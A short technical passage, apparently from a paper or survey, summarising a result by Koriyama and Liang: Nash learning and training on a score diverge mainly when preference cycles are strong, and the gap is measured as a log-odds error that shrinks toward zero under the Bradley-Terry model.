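Koriyama and Liang similarly conclude that the choice between Nash learning and training on a score matters mainly when cycles are strong. They measure how far preferences depart from a scale by the largest error that remains under the best possible scores. In log-odds, this error is zero under the Bradley-Terry model, 0.21 in the running example and 0.85 in the 70% cycle. They prove that as the error shrinks, the result of Nash learning approaches that of training on a score.
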